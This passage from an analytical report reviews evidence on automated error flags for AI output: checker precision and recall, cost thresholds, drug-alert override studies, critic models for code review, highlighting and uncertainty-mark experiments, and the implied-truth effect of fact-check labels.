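If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes were independent of one another, 99.4% of fully correct 100-step chains would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.95^100). Even with a false-positive rate of 0.18%, about one in six would. A reader who took any flag as a sign of an error would misjudge all of these chains.

Treating false flags as independent is only an approximation, because they tend to cluster. ReasonDiag's inherited flags, for example, help explain why its precision ranged from 0.05 on one chain to 0.79 on another. False flags also cluster by topic. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real references from 2021–2023 but 76% of those from 2024–2025, much of which its training data didn't cover. A chain of thought about recent events could attract false flags for the same reason.

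Bunching changes how false flags are spread across chains but not their average number, so the precision formula still holds over many chains. Suppose the checker still puts an average of five false flags on each correct chain, but they always come in runs of ten. Then only about 39% of correct chains would have any false flags, and each of those would have at least ten.

### When is a flag worth showing?

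A precision of 25% may be acceptable or useless, depending on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a step is wrong, Cm the cost of a missed error and Cf the cost of a false flag. Staying silent costs p × Cm on average, and flagging costs (1 − p) × Cf. Flagging is cheaper when

> p > Cf ÷ (Cf + Cm)

This follows the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The average flag in the first example is above that threshold, but the average flag on the better model's reasoning, at 7%, is below it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and both averages are below it.

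The threshold applies to each flag separately. A tool whose flags are right 25% of the time on average may include some that are right 60% of the time and others that are right 3% of the time, and it would do better to hide the 3% group. To do that, the developer needs to know p for each flag, and a confidence score can be a poor guide to p. Suppose a checker's flags with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on a test where half the steps are wrong. On a chain with 2 wrong steps in 100, flags with the same score would be right only about 7.5% of the time, which is below the 10% threshold.

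Checking also takes time when the flag is right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI built a program that reviews code and comments on possible bugs. They wanted comments with the highest value of

> P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Assume a correct flag saves 9 units, checking any flag uses 1, and a false alarm does 1 unit of further damage. A flag is then worth showing only if its probability of being correct is above (1 + 1) ÷ (9 + 1), or 20%. The flags in the worked example would be just above that threshold.

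### Does recall matter more than precision?

Chen and colleagues favoured recall in ReasonDiag because a false flag takes less effort to check than a missed error takes to find. They also cite earlier research in which users of an AI system preferred recall to precision, though users may not prefer what helps them most. The worked example supports their argument, since a reader who checks the 6.5 flagged steps finds 80% of the errors while doing 6.5% of the reading. But this works only if checking a flag takes little effort and readers do it.

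The time needed to check a flag depends on the error. ReasonDiag's users could settle a plain factual error at once from the evidence shown with the flag, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. At Tencent, the five developers and reviewers whom Du and colleagues interviewed estimated that each alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes, because a second person rechecks any alarm that the first considers false. At ten minutes each, the false flags in the worked example would take about 50 minutes to check.

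Low precision does harm if readers accept flags without checking them. A reader who deleted or rewrote every flagged step would remove 1.6 errors on average but spoil up to 4.9 sound steps, so the chain would go from 2 faulty steps to as many as 5.3.

Readers may also start to ignore flags. If a checker has a recall of 0.8 but readers open only one flag in five, and are no more likely to open the correct ones, the flags will lead them to only 16% of the errors. A more cautious checker with a recall of 0.4, whose flags they always read, would lead them to 40%, two and a half times as many.

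Trębacz and colleagues chose precision for this reason, accepting somewhat lower recall to gain developers' trust. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only roughly measures precision, because a developer can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a good one. They consider an over-sensitive checker acceptable while training a model, when no person has to read the flags.

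Kim and colleagues argue for prioritizing recall when missing a fake would have serious consequences or when people will filter the flags later, and for prioritizing a low false-positive rate when fakes are rare and reviewers are short of time. Someone reading a chatbot's answer alone is usually closer to the second case, unless the answer concerns something like a drug dose.

### How doctors respond to drug alerts

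Hospitals have collected many figures on how people respond to frequent warnings. Prescribing software alerts doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors can override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode 79.8% of them on average (95% confidence interval 73.0–86.7%), and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies.

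An overridden alert may still be correct. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%), so in about three out of five overrides the doctor said they would follow the advice. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides were inappropriate, and only five studies looked at what happened to patients.

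Alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead people to ignore useful ones as well, is the usual explanation for high override rates, but the evidence for it is weaker than those rates suggest. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue. In one study they discuss, override rates varied considerably by type of alert, whereas a doctor who had stopped paying attention would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate.

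They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting drop, from an established baseline, in how often people respond appropriately to alerts. A developer could measure this for flags on reasoning by planting a few known errors and recording how often readers act on the flags for those errors over the following weeks.

People don't always ignore flags when most of them are wrong. At Tencent, people examine every alarm, even though at least three in four are false, because the company's review process requires it. Chatbot users don't have to examine flags and can ignore one without even clicking to dismiss it, so they may well ignore flags at least as often as doctors override alerts.

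## Do readers find more errors when flags are shown?

Flags can make readers more suspicious of everything, so that they find more errors but also reject more sound passages. To show that flags improve readers' judgment, an experiment has to report separately how well they judged correct and incorrect text. Several of the best-known experiments report only one of these results or combine the two.

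### Critiques of summaries and code

OpenAI ran the early experiments to help the people who rate its models' answers. Models learn from the ratings, so a rater who overlooks an error rewards the model for making it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes training language models to criticise summaries of short texts. In one example, a story describes a quiet king called Steve who does all the work himself. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting is a video game.

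People looking for flaws in the summaries found about 50% more when they could see the model's critiques. They found more in summaries by models, by people, and by people trying to mislead. In the misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. However, the critiques directly supplied about as many flaws as unaided people found in total, which implies that the aided group found only about half that number themselves.

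The 50% figure is a count of flaws, so it doesn't show how often a critique led someone to fault a sound summary. The researchers built the model to criticize even a perfect summary, although it also gave a separate score for whether the summary had any flaw.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers used the altered programs and descriptions to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that quotes code and comments on what may be wrong with it.

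On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, without knowing which were which. But a human rater had already caught each of those errors, so the test left out the natural errors that people overlook, where a critic would be most useful. On inserted bugs, which are harder to spot, the critic caught many more than contractors did. Both test sets contained only code with known bugs, so neither shows how often the critic would flag correct code.

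CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, so McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per review. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams' reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by people alone, but not more than CriticGPT's own reviews. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but still more than reviews by people alone. The contractors seem to have been useful mainly for removing false flags.

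The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers.

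The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates the effect of showing the critique. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general, so part of the gain would come from choosing which answers to recheck. In about three cases out of four, the critic's objections made no substantial difference to the rating, as one might expect when most of the answers are good.

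### Code review since 2024

Later work on code has been less encouraging about serious errors. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews of Java and Python programs, some starting from an automatically generated review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automatic reviews changed where people looked and helped them find more minor issues, but not more severe ones, and did not save time or make the reviewers more confident. With 72 reviews spread over three conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain on severe bugs.

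Industry figures mostly record whether developers accept automated review comments. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, yet most of those surveyed noticed only a minor improvement in code quality. Both results would make sense if many of the comments were correct but unimportant.

The critic models in both OpenAI studies are several generations old, and a current model would surely catch more bugs and report fewer that don't exist. There is less reason to think people have become better at using the advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output with various kinds of help. It concludes that useful help is hard to provide when the judges know, as most chatbot users do, that the AI is usually but not always right.

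### Highlighted facts in a chain of thought

The clearest experiment on reasoning highlighted key facts rather than errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then write a chain of thought with matching tags wherever a step used one of those facts. The interface displayed the tags as colours. In the library argument, a highlight would connect the 50 Sundays in a calculation to their mention in the question.

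The researchers collected 120 such answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them correct, and made a plain copy of each by removing the colours. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each as correct or incorrect, within two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

| Version shown | Correct answers judged correct | Incorrect answers judged incorrect | Average time |
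|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 seconds |
| Plain | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 seconds |

When students saw the highlights, their acceptance rate rose by about 6 points for correct answers and about 17 points for incorrect ones, from 28% to 45%. Since the wording was the same in both versions, only the highlights or chance could explain the difference. Individual scores had standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, and each group had around 30 students, so the increase for correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the increase for incorrect answers probably isn't.

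Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy on real questions. The figures support this if more than about three-quarters of the answers are correct. If 90 out of 100 were correct, readers would judge about 82 of the 100 correctly with highlights and about 78 without. But they would accept four or five of the ten wrong answers with highlights, compared with about three without.

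With these numbers, highlighting prevents about five needless rejections for every 1.7 extra errors it lets through, so plain text is better when a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a needless rejection. That is probably true for someone checking a dose or a contract.

The highlights did not indicate whether an answer was right, because the model coloured its wrong answers the same way as its right ones. Readers may take a visible link to the question as a sign of care, even when the step that uses the linked fact is wrong. An error flag suggests that something is wrong, so it might not have the same effect.

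### Interactive layouts

Highlights worked better as part of a layout that makes people go through the steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive. The first interactive format split the text into steps that the reader could page through, the second set the solution out like computer code, and the third drew it as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the results that use it. All three kept a summary of the problem in view and gave each variable its own colour.

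The analysis covered 125 students, after the researchers excluded four whose answering times were extremely short or long. Each student saw ten solutions and said whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. No format marked the wrong step.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
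| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column combines correct and incorrect solutions, and nine of each student's ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. Based on that column alone, the interactive layouts might only have made students more suspicious.

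The second column is better evidence, because merely suspecting an error doesn't help a reader identify the faulty step among four to seven. Students using the diagram identified it 85.2% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than those reading text. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, locating the step and time, which looks like a copying mistake, so the pairwise comparisons between formats are more reliable. Those comparisons favour each interactive layout over text on both accuracy measures.

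Oddly, colours did harm in one experiment but seem to have done none in the other. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit and asked readers to find the faulty step, which forces them to examine each step, whereas the students in the highlighting experiment had two minutes and only had to accept or reject. The interactive study also provides very little evidence about sound reasoning, since each student saw just one correct solution. Still, it compared its layouts with plain text, unlike the ReasonDiag interviews.

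### Uncertain words, a disclaimer and a hidden answer

A mark can also show where the model's confidence was low. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this kind of mark with two simpler ways of discouraging blind trust. They recruited 400 Americans online and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. On the logic questions, the advice was as likely to be wrong as right.

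The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the advice. The first was the advice alone, and the second added a request to verify it. The third marked words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so the reader had to work out which one it supported.

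The coloured words were not strictly error flags, because a model can be uncertain about a choice between harmless synonyms and confident in a mistake.

Bo and colleagues then looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, so the person had to choose between them. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and ignoring right advice is under-reliance. The last column below shows how many good choices people would make at these rates if they received 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice.

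| Version (logic questions) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice ignored | Good choices in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 110 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 121 |

Highlighting cut over-reliance from 56% to 38%, but people also followed right advice less often. They made 18 more good choices when the advice was wrong and 14 fewer when it was right, so the highlights mostly made them warier of all advice. Measuring only over-reliance would be misleading, because someone who ignored all advice would have none, yet would make only 100 good choices in 200, as many as by tossing a coin.

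To measure whether people could tell good advice from bad, Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 for the advice alone and 1.35 with highlighting, a difference that could be chance. Only the disclaimer, at 1.62, was a statistically significant improvement over the advice alone.

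Highlighting would look worse if the advice were usually right. If nine in ten of the conflicting pieces of advice were right and people followed them at the same rates, they would choose well about 64% of the time with the advice alone and 53% with highlighting. These numbers are rough because the drop in following right advice was not statistically significant on the logic questions. On the jar task, highlighting significantly reduced how often people adopted good advice almost in full, from 47% to 30%, and none of the three versions improved the ratio.

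People's own impressions were unreliable. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Highlighting also slowed their reading and led them to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

The disclaimer's success is surprising and may depend on how the study was run. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies, including the one by Bo and colleagues, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. Bo and colleagues made people answer first, which already encourages thought, and showed the disclaimer only a few times. They accept that readers might stop noticing it with longer use, as doctors may with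 drug alerts.

According to the review, source citations and visible inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. This gives some support to flags that direct readers to a particular weak point. But Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, and few recorded whether they had doubted or checked it. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) measured trust instead. Highlighting increased users' trust in the model, but the researchers had written the answer and its scores by hand, so the result is weak evidence of whether highlighting helps readers catch real errors.

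### A browser tool that highlights fallacies

*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) comes closest to testing fallacy flags on ordinary readers. It is a study of a browser extension of the same name, which uses a small Llama model to highlight suspected personal attacks, appeals to authority, popularity and emotion, and questionable claims about causes. A reader who points at a highlight sees the name of the fallacy and an explanation, and can also open suggested web searches and questions to think about.

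Lim and colleagues told participants that the tool detected fallacies with 84% accuracy. That figure is the tool's precision on a test of 531 textbook fallacies and 99 statements of scientific fact. The tool gave a fallacy name to 519 of these passages, and 84% of the names were right. Its precision would probably be lower on ordinary text, where fallacies are less common. The test also contained no sound arguments that resemble fallacies.

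Eighteen people used the tool on one Reddit post and worked without it on another. Human users wrote the posts, and each contained four of the tool's highlights. For each post, participants had 15 minutes to pick the two most dubious passages and write a message about each one to inform later readers.

People started an average of 4.06 searches with the tool, compared with 2.89 without it, and opened more of the results. Clicks on the tool's suggested searches counted towards these totals, so the increase may partly be because the tool made searching easier. Workload was slightly but not significantly lower with the tool, and people were equally satisfied with what they had written.

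Lim and colleagues did not measure whether people found more errors. They had no answer key for the posts, so they could not score the passages participants chose or compare reactions to correct and incorrect highlights. Their evidence about errors came from interviews. Some participants noticed unsupported statements that the tool had missed. Few opened the explanations, and people generally treated a highlight as a sign of possible trouble, whatever the fallacy. Three said they had dismissed a claim as false because the tool had found a fallacy in it.

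A study of this size can show how people use a tool and what annoys them about it. It can also detect large differences, especially when each person tries both conditions. It cannot give reliable rates. For example, three people out of 18 is 17%, but the true share among similar users could plausibly be between about 4% and 41%.

There appears to be no published randomised test of fallacy flags on AI-written arguments. Nahar and colleagues varied who readers thought had written an argument, but showed them no flags. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional wording added by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies, which is a reason to want flags but not evidence that they work. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same arguments either with or without flags. It would need to include sound arguments that the software flags by mistake, such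 as the one citing Dr Hale, to show whether readers check a flag or accept it without checking.

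## Do readers trust unflagged text more?

Flags may also change how people read unflagged sentences. A council member who sees three flags on the library argument might assume the other seven sentences passed a check, including those with the £1,200 staff cost and the third librarian, two errors the program missed. Experiments on news headlines suggest this implied-truth effect is small. Some of the extra trust is also justified, because a good checker leaves fewer errors in unflagged text.

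### Why a missing warning is evidence

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* and showed with a model that even a perfectly rational reader would be subject to it. The reader starts with beliefs about whether a headline is true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often they make mistakes. On seeing a warning, or no warning, the reader updates by Bayes' theorem.

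In a simple version, p is the initial belief, c is the chance that someone checked the headline, and e is the chance that a checker reaches the wrong verdict. Checkers attach a warning to every headline they judge false. A true headline then goes without a warning with probability 1 − ce, and a false one with probability 1 − c(1 − e), so

> belief after no warning = p(1 − ce) ÷ [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

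Suppose a reader gives a headline a 0.5 probability of being true and thinks that checkers look at half of all headlines and err one time in ten. A warning lowers the reader's belief to 0.1, and the lack of one raises it to 0.63. If the reader thinks that checkers look at only one headline in ten, the lack of a warning raises belief to just 0.52. Belief rises whatever share of headlines is checked, as long as checkers are right more often than wrong. David Rand, one of the four researchers, calls the inference "perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

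The model also suggests that checkers could fix this by marking the headlines they find true as well as those they find false. An unmarked headline would then be one that nobody has checked. True and false headlines go unchecked equally often in the model, so belief in an unmarked headline stays at 0.5. In practice, checkers may pick the most suspicious claims first, in which case an unmarked headline would still be slightly more likely to be true.

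### The two headline experiments

In July and August 2017, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. One group saw no warnings. The other saw six of the false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning Facebook was using at the time. The researchers converted the four-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

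| Headlines | Average rating, no warnings shown | Average rating, six warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| False, without one | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without one | 0.530 | 0.542 |

In the regression, the estimated effect of a warning was −0.032 and the estimated implied-truth effect was +0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The implied-truth effect was about the same for true and false headlines and did not depend on whether a headline suited the reader's politics. The researchers asked some of the people who saw warnings what an unmarked headline meant, and 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified it.

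An effect of 0.011 is tiny, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook, and much smaller than the warnings justified. Of the 18 unmarked headlines, 12 were true, so an unmarked headline was true 67% of the time, compared with 50% for all 24. If ratings are treated as probabilities, a reader who rated a false headline at 0.22 and knew that half of the false headlines carried warnings should have raised that rating to about 0.36 if it had no warning. Participants didn't know that proportion, and their average rating rose to 0.229.

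The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants all said they sometimes shared political content on social media. The researchers told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, then asked whether they would consider sharing each one, so the experiment measured willingness to share, not belief. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The last two rows of the table are averages calculated from the other rows.

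| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became 6.4 points more willing to share the false headlines that were left unstamped. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, as the model predicted, and reversed it slightly. The share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

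Even without the "TRUE" stamps, the warnings did more good than harm. Willingness to share false headlines fell by almost nine points overall, and willingness to share true ones rose. But the checkers in this experiment caught three-quarters of the false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fact-checkers catch fewer than a third, the added belief in unflagged false headlines could outweigh the reduced belief in flagged ones. The break-even point is about 32% based on the sharing figures and about 26% based on the belief figures from the first experiment. A flagging tool with a recall of 10% for some type of error would be well below both. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that the implied-truth effect stays the same size when warnings are rare. In the model, the effect shrinks when readers think that checkers look at few headlines.

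### How robust is the effect?

The closest thing to an independent test is an experiment that Clayton, Blair and colleagues ran in May 2017, before the main experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, and reported in *Real Solutions for Fake News* (2021). In it, 2,561 people rated three true and six false headlines on a four-point scale, and some groups saw tags on four of the false ones. The tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" lowered the average rating of the tagged headlines by 0.24 points, and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34.

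Clayton and colleagues' experiment can't confirm or rule out the effect that Pennycook and colleagues found, though it does make a large effect on belief unlikely. According to their abstract, the tags did not affect the perceived accuracy of unlabelled headlines. But their estimates for untagged false headlines were +0.02 in the "Disputed" group and +0.04 in the "Rated false" group, and the effect that Pennycook and colleagues found is about 0.03 on the same scale. To detect an effect that small reliably, each comparison would have needed a standard error of about 0.012, and the actual standard errors were 0.05 and 0.04. Clayton and colleagues say that they lacked the precision.

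Evidence about the flagged headlines is much stronger. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce belief in misinformation and its spread, by an amount that depends on the label's design and the content it marks. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that labels reduced belief in and sharing of the posts they marked, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. Those experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts, which left few that could gain from an implied-truth effect, so they don't show what happens when a checker misses most of the errors.

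The implied-truth effect on belief in headlines looks real but very small. The evidence comes mainly from one large experiment, plus a smaller one with similar estimates that might be due to chance. The effect on sharing is larger but comes from a single experiment that measured intentions to share.

Readers probably have more reason to treat an unflagged reasoning step as checked than an unflagged headline on Facebook, because software that reviews a whole chain of thought has presumably looked at every step. But most steps are sound, and a reader who already gives each step a probability of 0.98 can't become much more confident in it. The effect may therefore show up mainly in how many steps the reader checks.

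### When is the extra trust earned?

In the earlier example, a checker with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 examines a chain of 100 steps, 2 of them wrong. On average, it leaves 0.4 of the wrong steps and 93.1 of the sound ones unflagged. The error rate among unflagged steps is therefore 0.4 ÷ 93.5, or about 0.4%, compared with 2% before the check. Readers are right to trust the unflagged steps more, even though most of the flags are wrong.

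In general, with b, r and f as in the precision formula:

> error rate among unflagged steps = (1 − r)b ÷ [(1 − r)b + (1 − f)(1 − b)]

The table keeps the base rate at 2% and the false-positive rate at 5% and changes only the recall.

| Recall | Error rate among unflagged steps |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% |

In the last row, the checker flags wrong steps no more often than sound ones, so an unflagged step is exactly as likely to be wrong as any other. One real system, the organisers' baseline at Touché, flagged sound and fallacious comments about equally often, so readers would have had no reason to trust its unflagged comments more.

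Recall also differs by type of error. Suppose the two errors in the chain are a contradiction and a missing step, and the checker catches 80% of contradictions but only 10% of missing steps. After the check, the chain still contains 0.2 contradictions and 0.9 missing steps on average. The reader is right to worry less about contradictions, but not about missing steps, because their rate has hardly changed. Missing steps now make up about four-fifths of the remaining errors, up from half, so a reader with limited time would do better to look for them in the unflagged text than for contradictions.

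A developer can give readers more reason to trust that an unflagged chain has no missing steps by prompting the model to look for them. At the rates Park and colleagues measured for a model that simply looked for errors, the odds that an unflagged chain has an omission are still 86% of what they were before the check. When the prompt asked specifically for missing steps, the odds fell to 20% of what they were, but the model also flagged half of the clean chains.

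Zhang and colleagues, who built the uncertainty predictor SPANUQ, measured how reliable unflagged text is. Five people judged 2,000 claims from the model Qwen3-14B, of which 18.6% were wrong. When the researchers set aside the 20% of claims that SPANUQ rated most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. When they instead set aside the 20% with the lowest model confidence, 16.4% of the rest were wrong.

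Those figures imply that SPANUQ's selection contained about 55% of the errors, while the selection based on the model's own confidence contained about 29%, little better than the 20% expected from marking claims at random. A reader would see the same number of highlights in both cases and couldn't tell which unmarked text deserved more trust. Even after SPANUQ set aside 60% of the claims, 6.3% of the rest were wrong, partly because the method can't find errors that a model repeats with confidence.

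### Unlabelled pictures

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half of the pictures were AI-generated, and half of the claims with each kind of picture were false. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels, and a control group saw none. The label described only the picture, so its absence was no evidence about whether the claim was true.

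People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled, human-made pictures. They were better at rejecting false claims beside AI-generated pictures, but also rejected more of the true ones. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. People still relied on the labels in a group where a third of the posts had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one.

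Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that readers may have trusted the platform to label every false claim, and that the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. If readers had taken a missing label as a sign of truth, they should also have believed more of the true claims beside human-made pictures, but belief in those claims did not measurably change. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no such spillover. Even so, the result is a warning that readers could misread fallacy flags in the same way. An argument without fallacies can still rest on a wrong date, as the library argument's fifth sentence shows. One participant in the Iffy-Or-Not study remarked that highlights may make people assume the rest of a text is fine. Lim and colleagues find this mistake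 understandable, even though the tool looks for fallacies and not for false statements.

### Uncertainty marks on AI answers

The nearest experiment on AI output is by Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click the links in an answer or run a Google search before choosing their own. They saw the AI's answers in one of four versions:

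- plain text
- text with a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer
- text with uncertain words shaded red
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score on each.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for plain text. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it checked outside sources less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain text, and ran a search on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. None of the versions made people's answers significantly more accurate.

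The direction of the drop in clicks is more trustworthy than its size. A separate analysis in the same paper puts clicks in the diagram group at 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The group's reported average is higher than both figures, which an average of the two can't be. This may be because the figures come from different statistical models.

These results fit the implied-truth effect. Someone who sees a few red words may conclude that the others are reliable, and someone who sees a doubt score on each argument may feel that the checking is done. But Villavicencio and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted the unmarked words, so the extra agreement might have another cause, such as a general impression that the tool was honest. In the diagram, every argument had a score, so there were no unmarked steps to trust. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that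 people may have felt able to judge reliability from the scores alone, but the diagram also changed the layout of the answer, and one participant reported not checking because the tool had summarised all the key information.

Word-level marks don't always increase agreement. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, similar highlights made people less likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Those participants had to answer before seeing the advice and had no links to click, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

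Researchers could isolate the effect by adapting the headline design. They would take a reasoning chain with an error the checker missed, show it to some readers with flags on other steps and to the rest with no flags, and compare how many in each group found the missed error. They would also need to record how many unflagged steps people examined, since extra trust might first appear as less checking.

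### Showing what the software checked

The best-tested remedy is the mark for "checked and passed". Pennycook and colleagues found that "TRUE" stamps removed the implied-truth effect on sharing, but every "TRUE" stamp in their experiment was correct. Software would also put its mark on errors it missed. If it marked all the unflagged steps in the worked example as passed, about 93 steps would carry the mark, and on average 0.4 of them would be wrong. With a recall of 0.1, an average of 1.8 marked steps would be wrong.

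Marking every unflagged step as passed would also defeat the purpose. The stamps worked because headlines without one had not been checked. If every step has either a flag or a "passed" mark, the mark only makes explicit what readers were already inferring. A "TRUE" stamp raised willingness to share a true headline by about five points, which was not significantly different from the increase for unstamped headlines when only false ones had stamps. A wrong "passed" mark might therefore mislead readers about as much as a missing flag does. It could do more harm if it stops people from checking at all, and the picture experiment suggests that readers would not quickly learn to ignore it.

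A safer rule would be to reserve the mark for checks that rarely miss anything, such as redoing a sum with a calculator. Few steps would qualify, though, and they would seldom be the ones readers most need help with. Readers may also take the mark to cover more than the check did. For example, the calculation of 300 hours a year in the library argument is correct, but it would still pass if the library planned to open for four hours instead of six. Amazon's checker has the same weakness, as the fake doctor's note showed.

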